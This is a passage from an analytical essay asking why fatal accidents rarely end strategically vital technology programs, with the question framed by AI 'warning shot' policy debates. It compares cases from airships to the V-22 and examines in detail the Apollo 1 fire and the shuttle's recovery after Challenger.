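# Why fatal accidents rarely halt strategically vital technology programs

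## The pattern, the terms and the explanations to be tested

A strategic program is a technology program that its government treats as necessary to national security or national standing. Examples include the American Moon program of the 1960s, nuclear submarines, the space shuttle and China's satellite launchers. Such programs handle enormous amounts of energy, often with machines that engineers do not yet fully understand, and many have had fatal accidents. After an accident, a program usually stops for an inquiry, makes some changes to design or procedure, and restarts. Cancellation is uncommon, and most of the programs that did end after an accident also had other problems.

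Investigators have studied these disasters mainly to learn why the machine failed. The political question of why the program continued has drawn new interest because of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many people in AI policy expect that a "warning shot", an AI incident short of the worst case that reveals a larger danger, would push governments to act. The newsletter The Option Space compared that hope with cases including Chernobyl and the ozone hole, and concluded that such events lead to international agreements mainly where institutions and workable solutions already exist. The older programs are the closest thing to evidence on the separate question of whether a deadly accident would stop the technology itself.

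### What counts as surviving

The claim under test is that after a fatal accident in a strategic program, the government usually pauses the program, changes its safety practices and then resumes it. The claim does not imply that resuming was wise.

A pause is a stop in flights, operations or construction that is intended to be temporary. A halt is the end of a program, or a stop with no plan to resume. Two other outcomes lie between these, and saying that a program "survived" tends to obscure them. A program has a narrowed mission when it resumes but permanently loses some of its earlier tasks. Retirement is a planned end of operations at a later date, often after a final set of tasks.

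A program survives if its sponsor resumes the activity that killed people, such as flying, diving or running a reactor. Its original mission survives, which is a harder test, only if the sponsor also restores all the earlier tasks and sets no end date in response to the accident. The space shuttle flew again after both of its fatal accidents, but its original mission did not survive either one. It lost its commercial satellite work after Challenger. After Columbia, according to *Origins of 21st-Century Space Travel* (Asner and Garber, 2019), President George W. Bush told NASA to fly it only until the space station was complete. A counterexample to the claim would be a program that its government treated as strategic before a fatal accident and then ended within a few years because of it.

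Whether an accident halted a program can also depend on how the program is defined. After the crash at Thule in Greenland, the US Air Force stopped flying bombers on constant alert with nuclear weapons aboard, but it kept the bombers and the weapons. This was a halt if the program was the alert flights, but only a narrowed mission if it was the bomber force. The sensible definition is probably whatever the sponsor funds and defends as one thing, which in this case was the bomber force.

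The table lists the accidents by date. Each pause runs from the accident to the next comparable flight or operation. The V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane, needs several rows. *Osprey Aircraft* (2025), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counts four fatal accidents and 20 deaths since 2022. An earlier GAO summary puts the grounding after the November 2023 crash at more than three months. The Marine Corps nevertheless received its 359th and last Osprey in July 2026 (Sampson, *US Marine Corps welcomes delivery of final MV-22B Osprey*, 2026).

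| Accident | Date | Deaths | Who died | Pause | What became of the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R101, British airship | October 1930 | 48 | Crew, officials and other passengers | No resumption | Halt in 1931 |
| USS Akron, US Navy airship | April 1933 | 73 | Crew and naval passengers | None; a sister ship flew within three weeks | Halt after the loss of that sister ship, Macon, in 1935 |
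| Hindenburg, German airship | May 1937 | 36 | 13 passengers, 22 crew, 1 ground worker | No resumption of passenger service | Halt |
| SL-1, US Army reactor | January 1961 | 3 | Military operators | No resumption at SL-1 | Halt for this reactor; other small Army reactors ran into the 1970s |
| USS Thresher, nuclear submarine | April 1963 | 129 | Crew and civilian staff | No fleet-wide stop, but limits on diving depth | Survived, with new safety certification |
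| Palomares, US nuclear bomber | January 1966 | 7 | Aircrew | No general stop | Survived, with fewer armed alert flights |
| Apollo 1, US Moon program | January 1967 | 3 | Crew | 20 months to the next crewed flight | Survived; Moon landing in 1969 |
| Thule, US nuclear bomber | January 1968 | 1 | Aircrew | No resumption of armed alert flights | Narrowed mission |
| Three Mile Island, US civilian reactor | March 1979 | None at the time | Nobody | Six and a half years for the undamaged neighboring reactor | Many cancellations of planned civilian reactors; naval reactors ran on |
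| Challenger, space shuttle | January 1986 | 7 | Crew, including a teacher | 32 months | Narrowed mission |
| V-22 prototype | July 1992 | 7 | Marines and Boeing staff | 11 months | Survived |
| Long March 3B, Chinese rocket | February 1996 | 6 by the official count; some outside estimates are far higher | People on the ground near the launch site | 18 months for this model | Survived |
| V-22, two crashes | April and December 2000 | 23 | Marines | 17 months after the December crash | Survived |
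| Concorde, supersonic airliner | July 2000 | 113 | 100 passengers, 9 crew, 4 people on the ground | 15 months | Resumed; retirement in 2003 |
| Columbia, space shuttle | February 2003 | 7 | Crew | Nearly 30 months | Resumed; retirement in 2011 |
| V-22, four crashes | 2022 to 2023 | 20 | Service members | Over three months after the last crash | Survived |

Among the airplanes, rockets and spacecraft that flew again, the pauses lasted from about three to 32 months. Only two rows, Long March 3B and Concorde, include public deaths, meaning deaths of people who neither worked in the program nor chose to use its technology. The record includes many crew deaths but very few public deaths, which seriously limits its use for reasoning about a technology whose accidents could harm the public.

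### Five explanations

The simplest explanation is that the sponsor has no substitute, meaning another technology or supplier that can do the program's job soon enough to satisfy the sponsor. If this is right, a program should end after a fatal accident if it has a substitute and resume if it doesn't. A program with several tasks should lose exactly those that a substitute can do. A program that ended without a substitute, or fully resumed despite having one, would count against this explanation.

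Security framing might have a separate effect by making a program politically harder to stop. An official who cancels a missile submarine has to explain why the country is safe without it. If this explanation is right, a program should become easier to end as the threat fades, even if the technology stays the same. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which traced the shuttle disaster partly to the turbulent politics that followed the Cold War, wrote that the Cold War had supplied the "most important political underpinning" of American human spaceflight. The government kept the shuttle after the Challenger accident, which happened during the Cold War, but retired it after Columbia, which fits the explanation. A program that kept all its support after its rival disappeared would count against it.

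Another possible explanation is money. Contractors want the work to continue, and legislators want it to continue in their districts. Political scientists call this influence of jobs and contracts on votes distributive politics. If it protects programs after accidents, members whose districts hold contracts should back resumption more often than members of the same party whose districts hold none. Work spread across many districts should also protect a program better than the same work in a few. Votes that followed party or ideology alone, wherever the contracts were, would refute the explanation.

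Astronauts, submariners and military crews knew the danger when they took their jobs, and the public may accept their deaths more readily than those of bystanders. If so, an accident that kills bystanders should lead to a longer pause or a harsher outcome than one that kills the same number of crew members. If the outcomes look similar, consent matters less than people suppose, at least to the officials who decide.

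An accident commission finds causes and recommends changes, but it may also make resumption possible by turning a general fear into a specific defect. After Challenger, the defect was a rubber seal, the O-ring, which turned brittle in the cold. If this explanation is right, we would expect sponsors to wait for the finding and repair the fault before resuming. Resuming without knowing the cause would count against the explanation, as would cancelling a program after a clear finding and a successful repair. The repair need not be complete, however. The NASA historian John Uri told the Concord Monitor that complacency crept back after the Challenger reforms and that many similar factors contributed to the loss of Columbia. Sponsors may be able to resume once they find a cause they can fix, even if deeper causes remain.

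These explanations can all be true together, and the famous cases do little to separate them. Apollo had no substitute, a Soviet rival, contractors across the country, a crew of professional astronauts and a fire whose causes engineers could remove. All five explanations predict that it would survive, so its survival favors none of them. Cases where the predictions differ are more informative. Concorde returned to service with a modified design but was retired within two years, which counts against the view that a repair is enough to save a program. Long March 3B flew again after killing people on the ground. The Option Space notes that Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, yet many planned American reactors never went ahead, while the Navy kept running its own.

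### How an accident changes policy

All five explanations concern resistance to change. Political scientists also have an account of how disasters cause change, and a fair test has to include it.

Its central idea is the focusing event, which pushes a problem onto the political agenda. Birkland's *After Disaster* studies earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as such events. He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, harms or threatens a definable place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. He calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will draw. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) repeats his definition and gives the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska as an example of a powerful focusing event. The spill broke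 a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

DeLeo and colleagues report that single disasters tend not to open the way to change, and that experience with a problem has to build up first. They add that much legislation after disasters merely sends more money to existing institutions, which is close to the best possible outcome for a program. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, concludes that events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but do not create new policies by themselves. He also describes how opponents of change try to slow the debate until alarm gives way to an accounting of costs. Pausing a program for an inquiry can have the same effect, even if nobody intends it. Birkland looks for the effects of an event in the two years after it, and NASA grounded the shuttle for longer than that after both fatal accidents.

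An event needs more than attention to change policy, according to an account that the political scientist John Kingdon published in 1984. He described three streams that run more or less independently: problems that compete for notice, solutions that experts have worked out, and politics, which includes the public mood and the balance of parties. A policy window is the short period in which the three can join. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, emphasizes the role of policy entrepreneurs, people who spend time and resources on tying their preferred solution to a current problem. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) observe that many windows open but most close before anyone has used them.

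The Columbia accident is an example of a window being used. A NASA planning team had worked since 1999 on goals beyond Earth orbit but had had no occasion to propose them. Asner and Garber recount that on the day of the accident, February 1, 2003, White House officials concluded that they could no longer put off major decisions about the space program. On January 14, 2004, President Bush announced a return to the Moon and an end date for the shuttle. The accident forced the decision, but much of its content came from existing plans. When no such plan exists, and in particular no plan for doing without the program, an accident is more likely to lead to a repaired version of the existing program.

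Securitization is the political act of presenting a matter as a security threat so that exceptional measures seem justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the theory in a 1998 book. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), someone with authority declares that something people value faces a threat to its existence, and an audience must accept this before emergency measures become legitimate. The standard example is terrorism, which governments have used to justify mass surveillance and war even though it kills fewer people each year than traffic, whose deaths societies take as given. In a strategic program, the machine is meant to help counter a threat, so after a crash officials weigh the danger of another crash against the danger of falling behind a rival.

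*‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the research, finds that the theory's founders left the idea of audience acceptance vague, and that one scholar proposed a change in policy as the sign of it. For accidents this test would be circular, because the decision to resume a program would be both the proof of the framing and the thing the framing is meant to explain. The evidence of framing therefore has to date from before the accident. The review also notes that in 2003 the British prime minister Tony Blair failed to persuade the public of the case for invading Iraq but won the vote in Parliament. A program may likewise need to persuade only the people who fund it.

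### The selection problem

Apollo and the shuttle come to mind first because they flew again and became famous, which distorts any list of causes drawn from them. Geddes (1990) gives the classic demonstration of this problem in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Scholars had looked at a few fast-growing economies, such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, seen that all of them repressed organized labor, and concluded that repression helped growth. Within East Asia, Geddes found that differences in repression accounted statistically for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Across a much wider set of developing countries, the figure fell to 7 percent, and more repression went with slightly slower growth.

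Apollo, the shuttle and the submarine fleet all continued after fatal accidents, and all had government backing and formal inquiries. Those two features can't by themselves explain why the programs continued, because the R101 airship had both and Britain still gave up airships after it crashed. Testing the explanations therefore requires including programs that ended.

Some of those are hard to find. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), argues that people forget the technologies governments chose not to build, or assume afterwards that these could never have worked. His list includes nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states undertook or considered. The list is good evidence that governments can drop a strategically promising technology, but weak evidence about accidents, since the motives he describes are mostly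 cost, treaties, infighting and concern about risk.

The word "strategic" is also difficult to apply, because people often call a program vital only once it has survived. We can settle a program's status from budgets, laws and official statements that predate the accident. By that standard, Concorde in 2000 was a small commercial service with a prestigious past, so its retirement is a contrast to the strategic cases, not a counterexample. Others might draw the line elsewhere. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, describes how such arguments get stuck in disagreement over the right frame of comparison. Choosing cases at random would not help much either. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, warn that random choice is likely to cause serious problems when the sample is very small.

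### What each kind of evidence can show

Case histories can show who decided what, in which order and for what stated reasons, but not how often programs survive or what would have happened if a substitute had been available. A program with several fatal accidents, like the V-22, provides slightly better evidence because the machine and the sponsor stay much the same from one crash to the next.

A paired comparison sets two similar cases side by side, such as civilian and naval reactors after Three Mile Island. It rules out whatever the two share, here the basic physics, as the cause of their different outcomes, but it cannot show which of their differences was responsible. Gisselquist points out in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that researchers have little clear guidance on how to choose the pair.

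Statistical studies of contracts and votes cover far more decisions than any set of disasters could, though most of those decisions had nothing to do with an accident. Polls record what people say they would accept, but governments do not always need their consent, as the Iraq vote shows. The AI incidents of 2026 involve the right technology, and observing them can reveal how officials and companies behave after break-ins and other failures. How they would behave after many deaths can still only be inferred.

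## The Apollo 1 fire and the recovery of the Moon program

Apollo's recovery from the January 1967 fire fits all five explanations, so the useful evidence is in the details, especially the limits of the repair and the NASA budget Congress passed later that year.

### A test that nobody classed as dangerous

On the afternoon of January 27, 1967, the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee climbed into their spacecraft at Cape Kennedy, Florida, to rehearse the countdown for the first crewed Apollo flight. The launch was less than a month away. The spacecraft stood on an unfueled Saturn IB rocket. Engineers called the rehearsal a "plugs-out" test because they would disconnect the outside cables to see whether the vehicle could run on its own power.

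Technicians sealed the cabin and filled it with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch (psi), about two psi above the air outside, which let engineers check for leaks. In space the cabin would hold pure oxygen at only about 5 psi. At the higher pressure used on the ground, the cabin held more than five times as much oxygen as the same volume of ordinary air, and a small flame spreads very fast in those conditions.

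During the rehearsal, Grissom noticed a smell like sour buttermilk in his oxygen supply, which was later found to be unrelated to the fire. Then a microphone stuck open, and communications became so poor that controllers stopped the countdown ten minutes before the simulated launch. In *The Accident* (1967), the Apollo 204 Review Board used instrument data to reconstruct what happened next. Just before 6:31 p.m., the voltage jumped. Ten seconds later the crew reported a fire, and within another 15 seconds the pressure had burst the cabin wall.

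White apparently began the standard escape procedure, which started with the innermost of three hatches. This hatch opened inward, so even slightly higher pressure inside the cabin held it shut. The fire raised the pressure faster than the relief system could vent it. Even without a fire, the procedure took at least 90 seconds. Workers outside, feeling their way through dense smoke, needed about five minutes to open all three hatches. By then the astronauts had died from inhaling toxic gases.

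The board never identified the ignition source with certainty, but its *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* named an electrical arc as the most probable one, near the floor on the left side, where power wiring ran close to the oxygen panel. The board was much surer about the conditions that made the fire deadly to the three people inside. Flammable material lay next to possible ignition sources. The wiring had defects in design, manufacture and installation, and a combustible coolant leaked repeatedly from soldered joints. When the contractor, North American Aviation, delivered the spacecraft, 113 significant engineering orders were still outstanding. Investigators also found a stray wrench socket when they took the cabin apart.

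None of the thousands of people who had worked on the spacecraft had classed the test as hazardous. NASA reserved that label for tests involving hazards such as fuel, explosives and high-pressure tanks. The earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft had used pure oxygen safely, and the Apollo 204 Review Board noted that this cabin had already spent more than six hours filled with oxygen above sea-level pressure. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) blamed overconfidence after these successes. It also found that designers had chosen some of the fatal features deliberately. They had rejected a quick-opening hatch because it might open by accident in space, and they thought they had removed every ignition source.

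There had been warnings. NASA had commissioned research on fires in oxygen-rich cabins. *Chariots for Apollo*, by Brooks, Grimwood and Swenson, reports that four months before the accident, a General Electric executive warned Joseph Shea, the spacecraft's program manager, about fires on the ground.

### The report Congress had not seen

On February 27, 1967, Senator Walter Mondale asked NASA's leaders about a critical report on North American. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, he was acting on a reporter's tip. The officials said they knew of no such report, or at least no unusual one.

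In late 1965, Samuel Phillips, the Air Force general who directed Apollo from NASA headquarters, took a team through North American's operations to find out why its work was late and over budget. The company was building both the Apollo spacecraft and the S-II, the second stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket. The *Phillips Report* (1965) found that the estimated cost of ten S-II stages had more than tripled and that major tests had slipped by over a year. Poor workmanship was causing high rates of rejection and rework. George Mueller, who headed human spaceflight at NASA, added in his own letter to the company's president that he had "absolutely no confidence that future commitments will be met". Time reported Phillips's testimony that NASA had considered taking away part of the company's work.

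NASA's witnesses told the Senate committee that the problems of 1965 had nothing to do with the fire. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy pointed out that the spacecraft had been on the production line during Phillips's visit and that nobody knew exactly what had started the fire, though they didn't claim a causal link. Mondale, angrier about the concealment, accused NASA and the company of deliberately misleading the committee, which first got the report from an unofficial source. The full committee was milder, saying that NASA could keep some dealings with contractors private but should have told Congress about trouble this serious.

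The quarrel damaged NASA's credibility without endangering the program. North American also kept its contract. Brooke and Percy suggested that the company may have performed badly because it believed NASA had no alternative supplier, which is the substitute explanation applied to a contractor. Changing builders in 1967 would have meant giving up the Block II, an improved spacecraft already well along in manufacturing. NASA instead hired Boeing to oversee integration of the whole vehicle. George Low replaced Shea at NASA, and North American replaced the head of its spacecraft division. The company received no incentive fee for the burned spacecraft and agreed not to charge for changes resulting from the fire.

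### What NASA repaired and what it left alone

NASA decided to fly crews only in the Block II, with further changes.

| Part | Spacecraft that burned | Spacecraft that flew with crews |
|---|---|---|
| Hatch | Separate hatches, the innermost opening inward; at least 90 seconds | Single crew hatch opening outward in about five seconds |
| Cabin gas on the launch pad | Pure oxygen at 16.7 psi | 60 percent oxygen and 40 percent nitrogen at 16.2 psi |
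| Cabin gas in space | Pure oxygen at about 5 psi | Pure oxygen at about 5 psi, after a gradual changeover |
| Materials | Nylon and other combustibles, with little control over placement | Beta fiber (a fireproof glass cloth), Teflon and fiberglass, with strict limits on what remained |
| Wiring | Poor protection and installation | Better protection and closer inspection |
| Oxygen lines | Aluminum with soldered joints | Stainless steel with brazed joints |

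Engineers ran more than 3,000 laboratory tests on over 500 materials to choose the replacements. NASA took longer to decide what gas to use in the cabin on the pad, and adopted the mixture only in March 1968, after burning full-size cabin mock-ups.

Many people wanted a nitrogen mixture in space as well. *Chariots for Apollo* gives three engineering objections: the spacecraft would have needed complete rebuilding to hold a sea-level atmosphere, a fault could have added too much nitrogen without anyone noticing, and moving between mixed gas and pure oxygen could have given the crew the bends. Popular Science's *Why Did NASA Still Use Pure Oxygen After the Apollo 1 Fire?* attributes the decision to keep pure oxygen to the need to reach the Moon on schedule. These accounts are compatible, since rebuilding the spacecraft would have taken time. NASA also accepted a known hazard in the first spacecraft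 due to carry a crew. Managers found that about 23 meters of its cable might burn, but left most of it in place because replacing it could have damaged other wiring.

The sponsor therefore resumed the program without knowing what had ignited the fire and without removing everything that could burn. This is hard to reconcile with the strict view that programs wait for a definite cause. It is consistent with a looser version of that view, because the board had described enough fixable conditions to satisfy Congress.

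Recovering from the fire cost little by Apollo's standards. Mueller told Congress in 1969 that the fire had added $410 million in direct costs, mainly for changes to the spacecraft. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences had earlier reported an increase of $472 million, from $22.7 billion to $23.2 billion for the whole program, and attributed most of it to the stretched launch schedule. Either figure is about 2 percent of the program's total cost.

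### How much time the fire cost

The stop covered only part of the program. Five days after the fire, Low restricted tests with concentrated oxygen, but in a message that Apollo Explorer reproduces, he told NASA's centers to continue preparing for uncrewed tests. The first Saturn V flew in November 1967 as Apollo 4. Apollo 5 tested the lunar module, the craft that would land on the Moon, in Earth orbit in January 1968. Apollo 6, the second Saturn V flight, had engine failures that April. Crewed flights began with Apollo 7 in October 1968, and Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969.

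Mueller put the delay to the first crewed flight at about 18 months, but the landing probably slipped by less. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, NASA's schedule just before the fire showed a possible landing before the end of 1968. The actual landing came less than seven months after the end of that year. The fire didn't cause all of that gap, because the schedule depended on machines that already had problems.

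The lunar module was behind schedule before the fire and had an unstable engine. Changes made because of the fire then delayed its deliveries by three to four months. In December 1965, Mueller had predicted that delays to the S-II, the Saturn V's second stage, would hold up the first Saturn V by three to nine months. *Chariots for Apollo* concludes that the accident gave these parts, along with the computers and the mission simulators, time to catch up. The lunar module still wasn't ready for a crew in December 1968, when Apollo 8 flew around the Moon without a lunar module.

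A reasonable guess is that the fire delayed the landing by a few months. Nobody can know how long the lunar module would have taken without the fire, and the inspections that followed may have prevented later failures. But the full 18-month pause is the wrong measure of the accident's political harm, because part of it didn't delay the landing and was therefore easier to tolerate.

### What Congress protected

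After the fire, Senator William Fulbright blamed the deaths on an "inflexible, but meaningless" deadline and asked for a full reappraisal of the space program, according to *Moonport*, NASA's history of its launch site. The New York Times also attacked the 1970 target, but President Johnson kept it. James Webb, NASA's administrator, had already said that a fatal accident would not stop the program, according to NASA's *55 Years Ago* (2022).

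Much of this argument was about the date. Brooke and Percy thought it would be no disaster to delay the landing into the 1970s for safety or cost, but they still wanted a landing. The committee's first recommendation was that NASA keep moving Apollo toward its goal.

The budget is better evidence of Apollo's priority than these statements, because Congress was cutting NASA's budget request in 1967. NASA's appropriation for fiscal 1968 was $511.1 million below its request, but only $50 million of that reduction fell on Apollo. Apollo made up about half of the roughly $5.1 billion request, so Congress cut Apollo's request by about 2 percent and the rest of NASA's by nearly a fifth. It refused money for Voyager, a planned robotic landing on Mars, and cut Apollo Applications, which would have used Apollo hardware for later missions. In August 1968 NASA decided to build no Saturn V rockets beyond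 the fifteen it had planned.

These cuts came when the Vietnam War and the federal deficit were straining the whole budget, and they weren't a punishment for the fire. The Senate committee found that the accident had no immediate effect on NASA's budget request, partly because suspending flights saved money. Even with money short and NASA's reputation damaged, Congress treated the Moon landing differently from the rest of the space program.

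Apollo may have continued partly because it was nearly finished. Much of the hardware existed, and a legislator with no interest in beating the Soviet Union might still have preferred to complete it. But this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because after 1969 NASA cancelled the last three planned landings even though its fifteen Saturn Vs were enough to fly them. The hardware was as valuable as before, but the United States had already won the race. The cuts also suggest that contracts alone gave weak protection, since Apollo Applications meant work for aerospace companies too.

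The Soviet Union responded similarly to a death in its own program. In April 1967 the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute lines of Soyuz 1, a new spacecraft, tangled during his return. Soviet crewed flights stopped for 18 months and resumed in October 1968, the same month as Apollo 7. The rivalry probably helped both programs survive, although each also had more time for repairs because the other was grounded.

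### Did NASA stop calculating the risk?

Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, argues that NASA protected support for Apollo by abandoning probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers estimate the chance of each way a mission could fail and combine the estimates into an overall probability. According to Jones (2019), in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*, NASA dropped the method because the results were frightening. One early calculation implied that 30 astronauts would die before three returned safely from the Moon. Jones's later paper, *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, describes an assessment that put the chance of success below 5 percent. The administrator supposedly feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended the work.

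The evidence for this is weak on the most important point. Jones takes the estimates and the administrator's motive from quotations in other people's works, and cites no order or memo from the 1960s that would date the decision. The timing is also unclear, because the 2019 paper attributes the calculation of 30 deaths to the team that first designed the mission, well before the fire, while the later paper suggests that the fire contributed to the alarm. If the analysis ended before 1967, it can't have been a response to the accident.

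The low estimate also fits badly with what happened. Apollo attempted seven landings and completed six, and the crew of the other mission, Apollo 13, came home alive. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of success, the probability of six or more successes would have been about one in ten million. Jones argues that fear of the risk drove people to reduce it. That is probably partly true, particularly after the fire, but the original estimate may have been far too pessimistic.

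It is also not clear that better risk calculations would have saved Grissom's crew, because a risk assessment includes only the failures that somebody thinks to list. Shea recalled insisting that there could be no fire "unless there's a spark or the astronauts bring cigarettes aboard". Jones may well be right that NASA dropped numerical risk estimates to protect Apollo, but for now the Phillips report is much firmer evidence that the agency kept damaging assessments from the people who funded the program.

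## The space shuttle after Challenger and after Columbia

The space shuttle consisted of a reusable spaceplane called the orbiter, an external fuel tank and two solid-fuel boosters. NASA won support for it with forecasts that one of the agency's leaders later disowned. Edward Aldridge, in *Assurred Access*, recalls that officials promised President Jimmy Carter launches at about a third of the cost of ordinary rockets, seven days of maintenance between an orbiter's flights, and about 55 flights a year across the fleet. On that basis, Carter decided in 1978 to make the shuttle the country's only means of launching satellites.

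Aldridge was a senior Air Force official who fought NASA over this policy, so his account is partisan, but he quotes a damaging 1983 memo by NASA's deputy administrator. It said that during the 1970s the agency had "inflated the mission model far beyond any realistic limits" to make each flight look cheap. In practice, an orbiter needed about sixty days between flights, and NASA had built four orbiters instead of five, so the fleet could fly at most 24 times a year.

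### How the shuttle came to have no substitute

Before Challenger, the government was getting rid of the shuttle's alternatives. Designers made new military satellites to fit the shuttle's 15-foot-wide cargo bay. NASA charged by the length of bay a satellite occupied, so satellites became shorter and wider, and many grew too large and heavy for existing rockets. Aldridge says Congress refused to approve any new military satellite unless it would fly only on the shuttle. Manufacturers of expendable rockets, which fly once, were preparing to close their production lines.

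In January 1984, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told President Ronald Reagan that relying on one launcher was a serious mistake and asked for a limited number of large rockets. NASA's leaders objected strongly. They saw the request as a vote of no confidence and expected the loss of military customers to raise launch prices for everyone else.

The White House's *National Security Launch Strategy* (1985) settled the dispute with a compromise. The shuttle remained the primary launcher, with a target of 24 flights a year, and the Pentagon committed to using at least a third of those flights for ten years. In return, the Air Force could buy ten large expendable rockets, a new version of the Titan, to fly from 1988. This small order kept a production line open. Without it, the government would have had far fewer alternatives to the shuttle when Challenger was lost a year later.

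### Challenger and the failures that followed

Challenger took off from Florida on January 28, 1986, after an unusually cold night. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster. *Analysis of NASA's Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident* (Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer, 2006) describes how the O-rings in one joint of the right booster failed to seal in the cold. A flame emerged about a minute into the flight and broke through the external tank. The vehicle broke apart 73 seconds after takeoff, killing all seven people aboard.

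The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against it. They did not want to fly below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers disputed their evidence, and the company's managers then overruled them. The engineers knew that hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights, but they had no test data on how low temperatures affected the erosion.

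The military's largest rocket, the Titan 34D, had also failed in August 1985, and the next one exploded seconds after launch on April 18, 1986. Titan 34D launches did not resume until October 1987, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Launch Vehicles*. On May 3, 1986, a Delta rocket carrying a weather satellite lost its main engine 71 seconds into flight, White House spokesman Larry Speakes (1986) reported. Delta had a 94 percent success rate over 177 launches, and its previous failure was in 1977. For a time, the United States could not launch its large satellites.

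After the failures, Congress paid more attention to space policy than at any time since the start of Apollo, according to *Space Policy*, a briefing for members (Humphlett and Smith, 1987). Yet the debate in Washington was about how many orbiters and rockets to buy, and hardly about whether the shuttle should fly again.

### What Washington kept and what it took away

By March 19, seven weeks after the accident, officials from several agencies had drafted a recommendation to replace Challenger. Their paper (CIA 1986), which the agency later declassified, called the shuttle an "irreplaceable, unique national asset". With the Soviet Union stepping up its crewed flights, they wrote, the United States "cannot project an image of hesitancy or faint-heartedness". The accident commission would not report until June, so they suggested making the purchase conditional on its recommendations to avoid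 seeming to undercut it.

The same paper argued that because the shuttle was valuable and another accident was always possible, NASA should not risk an orbiter to launch satellites that ordinary rockets could carry. Framing the shuttle as a security matter helped protect the program, but it also supported taking away part of its mission.

A White House group met on April 18 to compare the options, and the meeting opened with news of that day's Titan explosion. The table uses figures from the CIA's *SIG(Space) Meeting, 18 April 1986* (1986), a file of declassified papers. The costs are additions to planned budgets. The shortfall is the number of launch opportunities lost by fiscal 1995, first at NASA's planned rate of 24 flights a year with four orbiters, and then at the 16 a year that most of the group thought realistic.

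| Option | Added cost | Shortfall at NASA's rate | Shortfall at the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three orbiters, no extra rockets | No total given | 69 | 118 |
| Four orbiters, no extra rockets | $3.5 billion | 35 | 97 |
| Three orbiters, more rockets | $5.0 billion | 22 | 71 |
| Four orbiters by 1990, more rockets | $8.1 billion | None (12 to spare) | 49 |
| Four orbiters by 1991, more rockets | $8.0 billion | None (4 to spare) | 53 |

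Buying rockets alone would have recovered more launches than buying an orbiter alone, though at a higher cost. The intelligence agencies' staff wrote in their briefing that three orbiters could meet the agencies' needs and that the agencies mainly needed more rockets. The staff still thought the country would eventually want a fourth orbiter. Only an orbiter would add capacity for crewed flight, because the United States had no other vehicle that could carry people into space.

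NASA had reason to discourage the search for substitutes. It resisted when the White House budget office repeatedly asked whether some of NASA's own satellites could fly on rockets. According to the briefing, moving many of them to rockets would weaken the case for another orbiter. At the meeting, NASA's acting head tried to keep policy language calling the shuttle "the primary" launch system, while most of the others preferred "a key element". Whether a program has a substitute therefore depends partly on whether its managers let others study the alternatives.

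Whether the shuttle should keep carrying commercial satellites was a separate argument. The Transportation Department had been preparing rules for a private launch industry for two years, and rocket makers wanted the government to promise to stop competing with them. The accident gave the department its chance, much as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict. NASA and the State Department warned that no such industry existed yet, and one satellite maker expected it to take four years to develop. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Weighs Ban on Private Shuttle Loads* reported that most of a Cabinet council still favored banning most commercial and foreign satellites from the shuttle.

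The Los Angeles Times editorial *Another Shuttle?* argued that NASA had not made a persuasive case for buying another orbiter, because the shuttle had never become cheap enough to replace ordinary rockets. But on August 15, 1986, Reagan announced that work on a replacement would start in fiscal 1987 and that NASA would no longer launch private satellites (White House, 1986). Time's *Brighter Future for Nasa?* put the price at $2.8 billion, partly covered by savings while the fleet was idle. The new orbiter, Endeavour, first flew in 1992.

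In December, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Directive Number 254* completed the change by calling for a balanced mix of shuttles and rockets, so that one failure could not stop everything again. NASA could carry a commercial or foreign satellite on the shuttle only if the satellite needed a crew or mattered to national security or foreign policy. The space historian John Logsdon concludes that these decisions abandoned the premise on which the government had approved the shuttle, that it would provide regular and affordable launches for nearly every kind of user. Afterwards the shuttle flew almost exclusively for NASA.

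The Pentagon moved quickly to buy rockets. By September 1988 it had ordered 23 Titan 4s, 20 Delta 2s and 11 Atlas 2s, and was having 14 old Titan 2 missiles rebuilt as launchers, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). In all, the Air Force wanted nearly 100 new rockets.

### The Vandenberg pad and the length of the pause

The clearest physical loss was the second shuttle launch site, which the Air Force had built at Vandenberg in California for $3.3 billion to put military satellites into polar orbits. Its first launch was due in July 1986, but that summer Aldridge, by then Secretary of the Air Force, put the site on hold until 1992. He expected to save $1 billion over five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vandenberg Shuttle Site on Hold Till '92, AF Confirms*. A planning paper from the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, proposed using such savings to help pay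 for the military's share of the recovery.

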